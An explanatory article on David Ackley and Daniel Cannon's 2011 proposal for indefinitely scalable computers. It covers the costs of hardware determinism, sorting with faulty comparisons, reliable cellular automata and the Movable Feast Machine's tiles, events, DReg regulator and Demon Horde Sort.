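# Indefinite Scalability: David Ackley and Daniel Cannon's 2011 Proposal for Computers That Can Grow Without Limit

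## The 2011 paper and the computer design it argued against

A computer design is indefinitely scalable if it can grow to any size without substantial re-engineering, limited only by outside factors such as money, space or power. In a short May 2011 paper, *Pursue Robust Indefinite Scalability*, David Ackley and Daniel Cannon of the University of New Mexico urged computer designers to adopt this property as a goal. They offered one candidate design, the Movable Feast Machine, a grid of identical small computers that each communicate only with their neighbours. Much of their argument is against the 1940s design that nearly all computers still follow.

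Ackley presented the paper at HotOS XIII, a workshop on operating systems in Napa Valley, California, where each speaker had ten minutes and then five for questions. His earlier work was on neural networks, including *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (1985), which he wrote with Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, and he told the audience that he was now trying to start again from scratch. Akoush, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2011), in *13th Workshop on Hot Topics in Operating Systems (HotOS XIII)*, the published report of the meeting, record that he won a laptop for "the most outrageous opinion, best expressed in person". (Their list of awards gives the two best-talk prizes to other speakers, although their summary of Ackley's session counts his talk as one of the two.)

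### Processor, memory and clock

A conventional computer has a processor and a memory. The memory is a long row of cells, each with a number called its address. Some cells hold the program, which is a list of instructions, and others hold the data. The processor fetches an instruction, carries it out and goes on to the next. An instruction might add the number at address 5,000 to the number at address 5,001 and store the sum at address 5,002. Engineers call the memory random-access because the processor can go straight to any address without passing through the others. A clock, which is an electrical signal that switches on and off billions of times a second, keeps the parts in step, and each circuit has to finish its work before the next tick. Chips now hold several processors, but each still works through its instructions in this way.

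The mathematician John von Neumann described the arrangement in 1945, in a draft report on a planned machine called EDVAC. According to *The Path to Best Effort* (Mannon, 2018), he considered having the machine do many operations at once but rejected the idea for simplicity. Ackley wrote that essay under the pseudonym Mannon, in the form of a report from 2039. He warns that everything in it dated 2019 or later is invented, but the earlier history is real.

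The whole design depends on a guarantee that Ackley (2016), in *Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation*, calls hardware determinism. The hardware carries out every logical step correctly for as long as the program runs, and if for any reason it can't, it stops the entire machine at once. A crash is therefore part of the guarantee, since a stopped machine gives no wrong answers. This is very convenient for programmers, because the same program with the same input gives the same output every time, and they don't have to write code to handle incorrect results from the hardware. Ackley points out that typical software ignores the possibility of hardware error altogether. The guarantee is very reliable but not perfect, and its rare failures matter more as machines get larger.

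Ackley described traditional computers as "deterministic, synchronous, centralized, and bounded" in the abstract of a seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. "Synchronous" refers to the clock, "centralized" to the processor that all the work passes through, and "bounded" to the machine's fixed size. He regards these as simplifying assumptions that reinforce one another, which makes it hard to change any one alone.

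Von Neumann also worked on a quite different design, the cellular automaton, which is a grid of sites that each change state by a rule based only on nearby sites. It has no central processor and no memory that every part can reach. He used it to study self-reproducing machines as mathematical objects. Most later researchers kept the conventional computer's synchronized timing, with all the sites changing at the same moment.

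### Reliable hardware, efficient software

The slides for the workshop talk, reproduced in part in High Scalability's *Pursue robust indefinite scalability with the Movable Feast Machine*, criticize the conventional design for following two commandments: "Hardware Shall Be Reliable; Software Shall Be Efficient." They call this pair computation's original sin. Six weeks later, Ackley (2011) called it a Faustian bargain in *Robustness in computer science*, his lecture slides for a summer school. Ackley (2009) had already described the traditional roles of hardware and software as "increasingly counterproductive" and in need of renegotiation in *Robustness in Depth*, the abstract of a talk in Albuquerque.

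The arrangement made sense when engineers adopted it. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, weighed 30 tons, ran about five thousand cycles a second and broke down daily or weekly. Programmers could not waste any of its time, while engineers made it more reliable through redundancy, meaning more equipment than the bare task requires. An analogue machine represents a number by a physical quantity such as a voltage or the turning of a shaft, and small errors creep into the result. A digital machine uses a whole wire for a single 0 or 1, and amplifiers along the way restore a drifting signal to a clean value. Ackley (2013) notes in *Beyond efficiency* that analogue machines could work out how to aim an artillery piece with fewer than ten amplifiers, while early digital machines used thousands for similar work.

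The hardware is robust because it is wasteful. Robustness here means the ability to keep giving useful results when parts fail or inputs are wrong. Ackley argues that it needs redundancy everywhere, in programs as much as in circuits. Making a program efficient removes that redundancy, which is why the slides call efficiency and robustness "mortal enemies".

The conflict shows up in ordinary programming habits. To save time, a program may compute an intermediate result once, store it and reuse it. If the stored value is wrong, every reuse spreads the error, whereas recomputing the value might have corrected it. Sharing memory between programs saves space but lets one program's errors affect another. An efficient program does more in each step, so a single faulty step does more harm. The processor-and-memory design has no barriers to contain the damage, because the processor can reach every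 address. On his summer-school slides, Ackley writes that "anything" can happen in such a machine after an error or a bug.

Ackley calls software written on the assumption of perfect hardware "CEO software", for Correctness and Efficiency Only. He grants that efficiency is key when demands exceed resources, but adds that many computers sit idle most of the time and could use that time to check their work. In *A Movable Architecture for Robust Spatial Computing*, Ackley, Cannon and Williams (2013) propose to stop leaving reliability to the hardware and to spread the responsibility upwards through every layer of software.

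### Von Neumann on malfunction

Ackley likes to cite von Neumann when arguing against the von Neumann architecture. In a 1948 lecture, "The General and Logical Theory of Automata", von Neumann said that a proper theory of computing machines would differ from ordinary formal logic in two ways. It would have to take account of the number of steps in a chain of reasoning and, in a passage that Ackley put on his slides, it would have to treat each logical operation by "procedures which allow exceptions (malfunctions) with low but non-zero probabilities".

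If each operation fails with a small probability *p*, a chain of *n* operations has about *n* × *p* failures on average, so a failure rate that is harmless in a short calculation ruins a long one. Von Neumann estimated that a fast machine might need 10¹² operations for a typical problem, so its failure rate would have to be well below one in 10¹². Engineers at the time considered a telephone relay excellent if it failed once in 10⁹ operations.

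Four years later he showed how to build reliable machines out of unreliable parts. As Ackley describes it, the method makes three copies of each signal and feeds them to a component that passes on the majority value. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the voting component itself fails with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability of roughly ε + 3η², where the second term covers the three ways two copies can be wrong together. With η at 1% and ε at 0.01%, the error falls from 1% to about 0.04%. The voting component must fail less than about 8% of the time or errors grow instead of shrinking, and no vote can correct an error made by the last component in the machine.

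Von Neumann's 1952 calculation is an example of what he had asked for in 1948, a logic whose operations sometimes fail. *von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a guess that the 1952 result reverses the 1948 remark, because designers who can push the error rate low enough can ignore malfunctions and keep ordinary digital logic. The industry went on to do more or less that. The calculation also assumes, as Ackley notes on the slide, that failures are independent of one another. If a single cause corrupts all three copies, the vote passes on the wrong value.

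### Sorting cards with a faulty comparison

At the workshop, Toby Murray, a researcher from Australia, asked whether there was a way to quantify the output error of a machine like the one Ackley proposed. According to Akoush and colleagues, Ackley acknowledged that this was hard but said that replication and repetition could reduce the error. In *Beyond efficiency*, he later measured the error for one small task on conventional software, sorting a shuffled deck of 52 cards.

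Ackley compared three standard sorting methods. Quicksort picks a card, divides the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, then does the same with each pile. Merge sort builds small sorted piles and merges them by comparing the front cards of two piles and taking the one that should come first. Bubble sort goes through the deck repeatedly, swapping neighbouring cards that are in the wrong order. Programmers look down on bubble sort because it is slow on long lists. By Ackley's account, it would take years to sort a billion items, while quicksort did the job on a laptop in under ten minutes.

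All three methods in the experiment used the same component to compare cards, and it gave a random answer on 10% of comparisons. Ackley scored each result by adding up every card's distance from its proper position. A perfect deck scores 0, a shuffled deck would average about 900, and a completely reversed deck scores 1,352, which is 52²/2. He tested the methods on 1,000 shuffled decks and plotted the average errors on a chart that runs from 0 to 300. Bubble sort, the least efficient of the three, had by far the lowest average error.

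Ackley gives two reasons. Bubble sort compares the same cards repeatedly, so a later pass can undo an earlier mistake. It also moves cards only one place at a time, so a wrong swap adds at most 2 to the score. In quicksort, one wrong answer early can put a card in the wrong half of the deck, and no later step will move it back, because quicksort never again compares cards from different halves.

Ackley himself raised the obvious objection that an efficient method could simply repeat each comparison several times. He found that quicksort and merge sort become competitive with bubble sort if they repeat every comparison six times and take the most common answer. In the 2018 essay, Mannon has a defender of efficient software argue for seven repetitions, which make each comparison 99.99% correct and still leave merge sort faster than bubble sort on a deck of cards. Merge sort needs at most 249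 comparisons for 52 cards, or 1,743 with seven repetitions. Bubble sort makes 51 comparisons in each pass and usually needs more than 40 passes, for a total of more than 2,040.

Ackley replies that repetition works only if the failures are independent, which von Neumann's voting scheme also requires. Real faults often come in bursts, and a person who is mistaken about the way to the station will give the same wrong directions when asked again. To test this, Ackley gave the comparison component a second fault that made it repeat its previous answer half the time.

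| Method | Average error with the repeating fault |
|---|---|
| Bubble sort | nearly 90 |
| Quicksort | over 550 |
| Merge sort | over 650 |
| Quicksort and merge sort, best of six answers | over 250 each |

Voting still helped a good deal, but it no longer closed the gap. This is a fair answer to the objection, though it covers only one kind of dependent fault, which Ackley chose. The 2018 essay makes the stronger claim that hardware may fail in any way, so software cannot rely on a description of the faults in advance. No sorting method could meet that standard. If the component always gave the opposite of the right answer, bubble sort would put the deck in exact reverse order, with the maximum score of 1,352.

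Elmenreich (2009), in *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms*, had already tested six sorting methods with faulty comparisons, expecting the efficient ones to suffer more. The results generally supported this, but other features of a method also affected how well it tolerated the faults. The blog Entropic Thoughts offers a more direct criticism. Its author reran Ackley's experiment and concluded that bubble sort succeeds because it stops only after going through the whole deck and finding it in order, not because of its repeated comparisons or short moves. The author added the same final check to insertion sort, which takes cards one by one and slots each into place among those already sorted. Plain insertion sort had an average error of 800, hardly better than no sorting. With the check, its average error fell to 0.16, compared with 1.84 for bubble sort, and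 it did much less work than bubble sort.

This weakens the slogan more than the argument behind it. The final check is redundant work that a programmer who trusted the hardware would leave out, so the robustness here did come from redundancy, as Ackley says it must. But a small amount of redundancy in the right place beat bubble sort on both robustness and efficiency, so one program can have both, even though the slides call them "mortal enemies".

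## What indefinite scalability means and what it rules out

In the definition that High Scalability quotes from their paper, Ackley and Cannon want growth without substantial re-engineering to be "open-ended" in the strictest possible sense. An indefinitely scalable machine is finite at every moment, but it never reaches a size at which its owners have to stop and redesign it.

Ackley uses the term "external limits" for outside factors such as money, land, power and cooling, and he doesn't consider them flaws in a design. An internal limit is one that the designer built in, such as a fixed address length or a central clock. A design with an internal limit is only finitely scalable, even if nobody ever reaches the limit.

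### Sorting programs, the Internet and cellular automata

The 2011 paper gives the example of a sorting program on a 32-bit machine. Each memory address on such a machine has 32 binary digits, so the program can use at most 2³² memory locations, or about 4.3 billion. Once the numbers to be sorted fill those locations, adding memory doesn't help until someone rewrites the program to use longer addresses.

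The Internet has the same problem. The older version of its addressing system, IPv4, also uses 32 digits. The newer one, IPv6, uses 128, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses. Ackley counts both as finite. He thinks the Internet could become indefinitely scalable through heavy use of anycast, in which an address stands for a service and the network carries each request to some nearby machine that provides it. Any number of machines can share such an address, so only the number of different services is limited. But the sender can't choose which machine answers, so a program that left data on one machine would need another way to find that data again.

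Cellular automata look more promising, since each site interacts only with its neighbours and the grid can extend in any direction. But the usual kind relies on every site following its rule perfectly and all sites changing at the same moment. In a probabilistic cellular automaton, each site's next state is partly random, so the design doesn't depend on perfect execution. Ackley thinks some automata of this kind could be made indefinitely scalable, and the Movable Feast Machine is his attempt at one.

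Local wiring alone does not make a computer indefinitely scalable. In *Trust, but Verify*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues (2026) describe their work on the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a very large chip with 883,350 processors in a 755 by 1,170 grid. Each processor communicates directly only with its neighbours, but data can leave the chip only at the edge. Doubling the grid's length and width would quadruple the number of processors but only double the length of the edge, so each processor's share of the edge would halve.

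### Names, distance and time

Ackley's slides for the workshop talk list three things the design gives up: fixed-width addresses and unique node names, global communication at logarithmic cost, and clock and phase synchronization.

An address of *b* binary digits can distinguish 2ᵇ tiles, so any fixed address length limits the number of tiles. Allowing longer addresses only postpones the problem, because each tile has a fixed amount of memory, and in a large enough machine a single unique address would fill it. A relative address such as "two tiles east and one north" avoids this for messages that don't go far, because it takes the same number of digits however large the machine becomes.

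If the longest route grows logarithmically with the size of the machine, doubling the machine adds only a fixed number of steps to that route. A hypercube network has this property and can join about a million processors so that any message arrives within 20 hops. If the processors are instead tiles in a square grid, 1,000 on each side, with links only between neighbours, opposite corners are 1,998 steps apart. Covering that distance in 20 hops would require links averaging about 100 tile widths. In a grid of a billion tiles, opposite corners are about 63,000 steps apart. A hypercube of that size would allow 30 hops, so the links on the route would have to average about 2,100 tile widths.

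Signals can't travel faster than light, so longer links take longer to cross, and no designer can guarantee a fixed time per hop at every machine size. Ackley therefore rules out hypercubes and hierarchical networks that depend on a fixed hop time. A hypercube also needs one more link on every processor each time it doubles in size, which means redesigning the processors.

The loss matters less if most messages travel short distances. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020), an analysis of how to run simulated evolution on large computers, points out that existing computing clusters have logarithmic networks. Without them, some patterns of communication need longer routes as the machine grows. But if the designer carefully lays out a branching tree of communicating parts on a two- or three-dimensional grid, the average connection length stays the same however large the machine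 gets.

The clock fails at a much smaller scale. A 1 GHz clock ticks every billionth of a second, and in that time light travels about 30 centimetres. In a machine wider than that, a signal from one side can't reach the other before the next tick. An engineer could delay the clock signal to the nearer tiles so that all the tiles still tick together, but would have to adjust the delays after every extension. Tiles could also keep in step without a clock if each one waited for its neighbours to finish a step before starting the next. But then one dead tile would hold up its neighbours, which would hold up theirs, until the whole machine stopped.

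Keeping processes synchronized slows down even ordinary clusters. Moreno and colleagues ran a simulation of evolving cells on 64 processes, each on its own computer in a cluster. Efficiency was 47% of what a single process achieved when the processes had to wait for one another, and 92% when they didn't. In a second task, which needed more communication, dropping the synchronization made the cluster 12.5 times as fast and reduced the error in the solutions by 73%. However, a program that runs without synchronization can give different results each time.

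### Principles from outside the paper

Ackley gave a fuller list of requirements in his June 2011 summer-school lecture. The designer has to specify a process for building the machine, and the machine has to work during construction. Communication must be local. Addresses must be relative, with no unique identifiers or global coordinates. There can be no "privileged points" in space or time, so the machine can't depend on any particular tile or moment. These four principles are from the lecture, not the paper, although two restate sacrifices from the workshop slides.

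In 2016 Ackley also ruled out any global reset or start-up time. A conventional computer begins in a known state when someone switches it on, but a machine that grows while it works has no single start-up time, because new tiles join others that may have been running for years. An order to restart would also take time to cross the machine, so the tiles nearest its source would be running again before distant ones received it.

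None of these lists bans central control, although "centralized" is one of the four features of conventional computers that Ackley wants to renegotiate. The other criteria already rule it out. A controller that can handle a million requests a second can serve at most a million tiles that each make one request a second. Its orders take longer to reach the outer tiles as the machine grows. If the machine can't run without the controller, the controller is also a privileged point. The criteria still allow a tile to direct its own surroundings, or an instruction to start in one place and spread, as long as the rest of the machine can carry on without it.

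### Why determinism fails at scale

Hardware determinism, the guarantee that the hardware either works perfectly or stops, has no particular size at which it breaks. Ackley argues that it fails gradually, and his argument rests on four premises:

- Any real piece of hardware has some small chance of making an error that it doesn't detect.
- The designer fixes that chance when designing the piece.
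- The owners can keep adding pieces and running the machine for longer.
- The guarantee allows no undetected errors anywhere in the machine.

Suppose each unit makes *f* undetected errors an hour on average. *N* units running for *T* hours will make *fNT* errors on average. If errors are independent, the chance of making none is exp(−*fNT*). The table shows the result for very good hardware, with *f* = 10⁻¹², or one error in a trillion hours, and a run of 1,000 hours (about six weeks).

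| Units | Average number of undetected errors | Chance of an error-free run |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 10⁹ | 1 | 37% |
| 10¹⁰ | 10 | 0.0045% |

A designer who knew that the machine would stop at ten billion units could make each unit reliable enough for that size. An indefinitely scalable machine has no maximum size, so the designer doesn't have that option.

Real errors are not independent. On one Cerebras chip, Moreno and colleagues found that about 5% of the data words copied out of a row of about 250 processors had flipped bits, while the calculations on the chip remained correct. When errors come in clusters, the same average number of errors spoils fewer runs, so the table understates the chance of an error-free run. But distant parts of a large machine fail separately, and adding parts adds more clusters, so that chance still falls towards zero.

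Present-day hardware makes errors far more often than once in a trillion hours. Silent data corruption is the term for wrong results that come "without any hardware indication" (*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, 2026). According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions to it in 54 days while training a language model on 16,000 processors. That is about one for every 3.5 million processor-hours, or nearly 300,000 times the rate in the table, and it leaves out any errors that nobody noticed. At that rate, a 1,000-hour run on the same machines would have about a 1% chance of avoiding such an error. Some errors fade as training continues, but *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that others do lasting damage.

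### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by adding redundancy. With an error rate of η for each copy and ε for the voting component, the three-way majority vote that von Neumann (1952) analysed in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* improves on its inputs only if

ε + 3η² < η.

The difference between η and 3η² peaks at 1/12, when η is 1/6, and this sets the 8% limit on the voting component's failures. To avoid depending on one final component, a designer can carry each signal on several lines and take the majority as the answer. More lines mean fewer errors, but a bundle of any fixed size still has some error rate, so Ackley's argument applies to it too.

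The computer scientist Péter Gács writes in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* that von Neumann's method also relies on dense, irregular wiring. Gács studies grids of identical parts that communicate only with their neighbours and fail at the same rate however large the grid is. He proves that such a grid can still compute reliably under certain conditions.

Even storing one bit is difficult. Keeping two copies and comparing them occasionally doesn't work, because over a long enough time errors will damage both between comparisons. Every part of the grid has to keep correcting itself. If each site copies the majority among itself and its four nearest neighbours, a large rectangular island of wrong sites survives. Even a site at the island's corner is wrong and has two wrong neighbours, so the wrong value has a majority of three out of five.

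The mathematician Andrei Toom found a rule that works. Each site takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. At the north-eastern corner of an island of errors, both neighbours are correct, so the corner site changes back. This exposes the sites beside it, and the island shrinks from that corner until it disappears.

*Quasicrystalline Gibbs states in 4-dimensional lattice-gas models with finite-range interactions* (2025) describes how Gács and John Reif used Toom's rule to make a one-dimensional automaton reliable. They replaced each site with a square layer of copies. At every step, Toom's rule repairs each layer, and then the original rule runs along the lines that connect the layers. If the noise is weak enough, the chance that any given copy is wrong stays below a fixed multiple of the noise rate throughout the computation. The side of each layer has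 to grow only with the logarithm of the computation's size, which is the number of original sites times the number of steps. Making the computation a million times larger, from 10¹² to 10¹⁸, takes about 2.25 times as many copies per site.

This construction isn't indefinitely scalable. All the sites have to change together, which Gács calls "unrealistic for arbitrarily large arrays". The grid is also three-dimensional, and every site gives off heat as it corrects errors. Each site needs its own escape route for that heat, so a solid block of them can't grow without limit. Ackley lists cooling among the external limits, but here the limit comes from the shape of the design, because a flat machine can lose heat through its surface.

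Gács's own automaton is one-dimensional and needs no synchronization. Its sites form blocks, and each block acts as a single site in a second, more reliable automaton. The second automaton's sites form larger blocks that simulate a third, and so on. It takes roughly two errors at one level to cause one at the next, so an error rate of ε becomes about ε² and then ε⁴. A long computation therefore needs only a few levels. These levels exist in the states of the sites, not in the wiring. Gács sketches a way to move a computation up to higher levels as it runs, so nobody needs to know its length in advance.

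This supports the feasibility of indefinitely scalable machines, but it narrows Ackley's case against determinism. No hardware can guarantee an error-free run at every size. Programmers could still work on a simulated machine that fails as rarely as they like, using redundancy that grows slowly with the size of the job, so they wouldn't have to handle errors throughout their own software.

Such a machine is a long way off. Gács's proof fills more than 150 pages, and *A local automaton for the 2D toric code* (2024) describes his automaton as "extremely complicated". He also assumes that faults are temporary, changing a site's state but never its rule, so his theorem doesn't cover a permanently dead tile or a persistent fault like the one on the Cerebras chip.

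Simpler rules can at least store a bit without a clock. Chakraborty and Lee (2026), in *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization*, proved this for a two-dimensional rule whose sites update at independent random times. One part of the rule spreads an island of errors sideways while another shrinks it from above and below, so the island flattens until it vanishes. But in earlier simulations, some related rules kept their memory with synchronized updates and lost it without them.

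### A very large finite limit

A sceptic might accept all of this and still prefer a design whose limit nobody will reach. Jim Gray took roughly this view in his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (1999). The computer scientist John Cocke had described the goal to him as an architecture that "scales up without limits". Gray replied that money, power or space must set some limit, and made growth by a factor of a million his goal instead.

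Ackley allows the three limits that Gray names, since all of them are external. Gray also wanted a research goal to have a simple test and intermediate milestones, which is a harder problem for indefinite scalability. Engineers can test whether a design grows by a factor of a million by building the machine, but they can't prove that the design has no limit by building a machine of any size. They can only examine the design for internal limits, as Ackley does with the Internet.

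Ackley answers the objection in his discussion of IPv6, where he imagines someone asking how more than 10³⁸ addresses could not be enough. He first replies that practical sufficiency is irrelevant, because allowing it would blur the idea. This defends the definition but gives no reason to adopt it. He also argues, "anecdotally at least", that every internal limit is a form of technical debt, a shortcut that creates extra work later. Globally unique names, for example, can run out, but they also need a central system to issue them and look them up, and attackers can forge them.

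These drawbacks are real, but most of them come from making names unique, not from having a finite number of names. An endless supply of unique names would need the same central system. The examples are therefore a better argument for relative addressing than for unlimited size. On the number of addresses alone, the sceptic seems to be right, since IPv6 has more than 10²³ for every square metre of the Earth's surface. The sceptic's argument doesn't apply to clocks and undetected errors, which already cause trouble in today's machines.

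## The Movable Feast Machine, the paper's proposed design

A chip designer normally decides which parts of a computer process data, which store it and which carry it between the two. In Ackley and Cannon's Movable Feast Machine (MFM), software determines these roles. The hardware is a flat grid of identical units, and small patterns of bits move around on it. According to the paper's abstract, which High Scalability quotes, processing, memory and communication belong to these "movable bit patterns rather than fixed locations".

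### Tiles, sites and atoms

Each hardware unit is a tile, a small conventional computer with a processor, a fixed amount of memory and direct links to the tiles beside it. Part of the memory keeps its contents without power and holds a control program, which is the same on every tile. The rest holds the tile's patch of the grid. Each grid position, called a site, is empty or holds one atom. Atoms are small patterns of bits, all the same size. Some of the bits give the atom's type, called its element, and the others can hold data such as a number.

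Because the tiles are identical, any tile can replace any other. A new tile comes with its control program. The rest of the machine can keep working while the tile is being added, and atoms from neighbouring tiles can then move onto it.

Mike Dahlin of the University of Texas asked at the workshop why the atoms were so small. According to Akoush and colleagues, Ackley answered that small atoms can move in a fine-grained way, which he considers essential for indefinite scalability. An atom of fixed size also fits into any empty site. But an atom can't grow, so a program that needs more memory has to spread over more sites, and its atoms have to stay organized even though none has room for a list of the others.

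### One event, step by step

The machine works through a long series of small steps, or events. Each event can read and change only the sites near one central site, and this neighbourhood is the event window. Ackley describes the cycle in his 2016 paper, with an element called Fork Bomb as one of the examples. A Fork Bomb atom copies itself into a random adjacent site, whatever is already there. Suppose that one sits near the edge of tile A, close to tile B:

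1. Tile A picks a site at random from its own patch, and it happens to be the Fork Bomb's.
2. The window around this site extends into tile B's patch. Neighbouring tiles keep copies of each other's sites along the border, and those copies have to agree. Tile A therefore tries to obtain a lock, which stops tile B from running a conflicting event. If tile B has already locked those sites for an event of its own, tile A can't go ahead.
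3. Once it has the lock, tile A reads the type of the central atom and runs that element's program. The program numbers the sites from the centre of the window. Fork Bomb's only instruction copies site 0, where the atom is, to site 1, which here means an adjacent site in a random direction.
4. Tile A stores the result, sends tile B the changes to the shared sites and releases the lock.

Tile A then picks another site at random. Other events can run at the same time anywhere on the grid, as long as their windows don't overlap.

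This cycle needs no clock, because each tile starts its next event when it is ready. It also needs no global addresses, because an element's program refers to sites only by their position in the window. Locks involve only adjacent tiles. A failed tile can block events along its borders, but its neighbours can keep running the rest of their patches, provided they stop waiting for locks that are never granted.

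A window contains thousands of bits, far more than the neighbourhood of a typical cellular automaton. If each site of an automaton is either 0 or 1 and its rule looks at a site and its eight neighbours, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible neighbourhoods, and the designer can list the result for each in a table. A window of 2,000 bits has about 10⁶⁰² possible contents, so each MFM element has a short program instead.

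DonHopkins points out in a forum post that a rule in an ordinary cellular automaton can change only the central site, whereas an MFM program can change the whole window. This makes movement much easier, because a single event can put an atom in a new site and clear the old one. Most elements move their atoms to a random adjacent site by default, so the atoms spread out like a gas.

### Determinism within one event

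The program in step 3 is mostly ordinary deterministic code. While it runs, nothing else changes the window, so the programmer can treat the window as normal memory. Ackley answers the charge that this brings determinism back by saying that the determinism lasts for only one short event and affects only one small window.

The order of events is still unpredictable. Suppose a Fork Bomb is next to an atom holding a number. If the tile picks the Fork Bomb's site first, the Fork Bomb may overwrite the number with a copy of itself, but if the tile picks the number's site first, that atom may move out of the way. The number can therefore survive in one run and be lost in another, even though both start from the same grid and carry out every instruction correctly. An element's program can't rely on anything it left in the window still being there at its next event.

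The small window also limits how far a bug in an element's program can reach in one event, but it gives less protection against faulty hardware. Since a tile is a conventional computer, an error in its control program could corrupt its entire patch and send wrong updates to its neighbours. Software that must survive such a failure needs copies of its data on other tiles.

### Speed, cost and distance

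On his summer-school slides, Ackley defines the average event rate as the number of events a tile performs each second divided by its number of sites. A tile that performs 100,000 events a second on 1,000 sites has a rate of 100. Adding tiles doesn't change this figure, because each one brings its own processor and sites. A larger machine can therefore do more work at once but doesn't finish any single chain of steps sooner.

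Akoush and colleagues report the criticism that the hardware would cost too much for the computing it provides. Ackley and Cannon partly accept this in the paper, ranking programmability "well ahead of" the most efficient tile hardware. Ackley later added that the design needs only conventional electronics manufacturing, so a company could build it, but it might still be poor value. Choosing sites at random also reduces the computing the hardware provides, since an event at an empty site does nothing.

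Communication is also slow. An atom that moves at random needs about *L*² moves to get *L* sites away, so travelling 100 sites takes about 10,000 moves. Dave Andersen of Carnegie Mellon University asked what advantage purely local communication had, and Ackley replied that it makes the architecture expressive. His recorded answer doesn't elaborate, and the limits on long links in a growing machine are a clearer justification.

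Those limits matter less on existing computers. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* extends DISHTINY, a simulation of evolving multicellular organisms, so that its cells can form long-distance connections. On existing clusters, these connections could use the fast networks that the MFM lacks.

### DReg, a population regulator

Copies of Fork Bomb would soon fill the grid. An element called DReg, short for dynamic regulator, keeps the number of atoms roughly steady instead. At each event, a DReg atom examines one random neighbouring site and follows the rule on Ackley's slides:

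| Neighbouring site | Action |
|---|---|
| Empty | Create a DReg with odds of 1 in 1,000; failing that, create a Stem atom with odds of 1 in 200 |
| DReg | Delete it with odds of 1 in 10 |
| Any other atom | Delete it with odds of 1 in 100 |

The DReg then moves at random. Stem atoms do nothing in this example except move at random.

The slide's example starts with a single DReg. At first almost every site is empty, so the DReg creates about five Stems in the 1,000 events it typically needs to create a second DReg. As the grid fills up, DRegs find fewer empty sites and delete more atoms. The population levels off when creation and deletion balance.

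A short calculation gives the approximate result. Let *e*, *s* and *d* be the fractions of sites that are empty, hold a Stem and hold a DReg. If the atoms are well mixed, a DReg's random neighbour is empty with probability *e*, a Stem with probability *s* and another DReg with probability *d*. The two balances are:

DReg: *e* × 1/1,000 = *d* × 1/10, so *d* = 0.01*e*

Stem: *e* × 999/1,000 × 1/200 = *s* × 1/100, so *s* ≈ 0.5*e*

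The three fractions add up to 1, so *e* is about 1/1.51. About 66% of the sites are therefore empty, 33% hold a Stem and 0.7% hold a DReg. I estimated these percentages from the rule without running a simulation, and the numbers on a real grid would fluctuate around them.

The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the grid, so the same rule gives the same densities on ten thousand sites or ten billion, and no part of the machine has to count the atoms. The population also recovers from damage. If a fault destroys half the atoms at random, the share of empty sites rises to about 83%, and DRegs then create atoms 2.5 times as fast as they delete them. A hardware failure could remove the last DReg, but the rule can't, because a DReg deletes only its neighbours.

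On his slide, Ackley calls this homeostasis, the term for how a living body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady. Later that year, Ackley and Williams made it the basis of an approach to computer design in *Homeostatic Architectures for Robust Spatial Computing* (2011).

The regulator works slowly. At these densities, a given Stem survives for about 15,000 events per site on average, which takes two and a half minutes on a tile that runs 100 events per site per second. About two-thirds of all events also do nothing, because they land on empty sites.

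### The Demon Horde Sort

One of the earliest programs for the MFM, Demon Horde Sort, sorts a continuous stream of numbers. It is named after Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that separates fast molecules from slow ones. Emitters on the right edge of a channel release Data atoms, each holding a random 32-bit number. Atoms called Sorters move the Data atoms to the left edge, where absorbers remove them. Small numbers should leave near the top of the channel and large ones near the bottom.

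Each Sorter stores the value of the last Data atom it moved. When it meets another, it tries to move that atom to the left, and also up if its value is smaller than the stored one or down if it is larger. For example, a Sorter that has just moved 500 and next meets 300 moves the 300 up and to the left, then stores 300. The stored value lets the Sorter compare two numbers that are never in the same event window.

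A single comparison is often misleading. A Sorter that has just moved 10 will move 20 down, even if 20 is one of the smallest numbers in the channel. The program therefore relies on many comparisons by different Sorters. Where the numbers are still well mixed, a number larger than 60% of the others has a 60% chance of being larger than the last number a Sorter moved, and so of being moved down. For a number larger than only 40% of the others, the chance is 40%. After ten moves, these two numbers are four rows apart on average, but random variation is about as large and can easily reverse their order. After 100 moves in a wide enough channel, they would be 40 rows apart on average, with random variation of about 14 rows.

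A longer channel therefore improves the sorting by giving each number more moves. The width sets the resolution, so a channel with 20 rows can separate the numbers into at most 20 bands, each covering about 215 million possible values. A wider channel allows finer bands, but numbers have further to go to reach the right row. Ackley says the sorting generally improves as the channel gets longer relative to its width.

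DReg maintains the population of Sorters. It works so much more slowly than they do that a programmer can treat their density as constant when analyzing the sorting. But under the rule on the slide, DReg can also delete data. At those odds, a number that took 1,000 events per site to cross the channel would have about a 6% chance of being deleted on the way.

Ackley acknowledges that the program doesn't sort correctly. He argues that no program could for this task, because the emitters release numbers at unpredictable times, so even the largest value at any moment isn't well defined. That is true of the task he chose, but a fixed list does have a correct order, and the Demon Horde Sort would still only approximate it.

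This also makes it hard to answer Toby Murray's question about measuring the error in the machine's output. The replication and repetition that Ackley suggested would reduce the error but not measure it. An engineer could give the sorter a known batch of numbers and compare the row where each one leaves with its proper place. That would give an error rate for one sorter under test conditions, but it wouldn't show how errors add up across many connected programs.

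### Wires, membranes and stored programs

Programs larger than a single window need ways to move data and to keep their parts separate. The 2011 abstract lists self-healing wire and simple cell membranes among the basic components, and Ackley and colleagues report simulations of both in their 2013 paper.

The wire carries data along a line of atoms. If each atom passes the data on at its next event, the data travels 100 sites in about 100 events per site, compared with about 10,000 for an atom moving at random. Repairs also have to work through event windows, so an atom at a broken end can close a gap in one event only if the other end is inside its window. Across a longer gap, the wire has to grow back piece by piece, and its atoms need some local information about which way to grow.

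A membrane is a ring of atoms that separates what is inside from what is outside, a kind of barrier that conventional memory lacks. The rings in the 2013 paper can also move. Moving a ring larger than an event window is hard to program, because its atoms have to move in separate events without leaving a gap.

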